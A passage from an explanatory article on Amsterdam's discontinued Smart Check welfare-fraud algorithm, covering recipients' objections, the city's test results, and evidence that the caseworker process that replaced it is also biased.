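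His more basic objection was to judging people by data about past behaviour, and the Participation Council's complaint about proportionality was similar. Even a perfectly balanced pilot would not have resolved either objection. The city stopped because of its test results, more than a year and a half after the Participation Council had told it to. If the results had been better, officials would probably have continued despite recipients' objections. Elected city councillors had even less influence at first, because they learned about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

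A right to challenge individual decisions might not have changed recipients' minds. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which uses Smart Check as an example, describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI. De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That might be better for recipients, but it would also require the city to search personal data.

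The objections to Smart Check don't show that the process that replaced it is better. Caseworkers again choose whom to investigate, even though the city's own test found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, told the journalists that the council had always said the existing system was discriminatory too.
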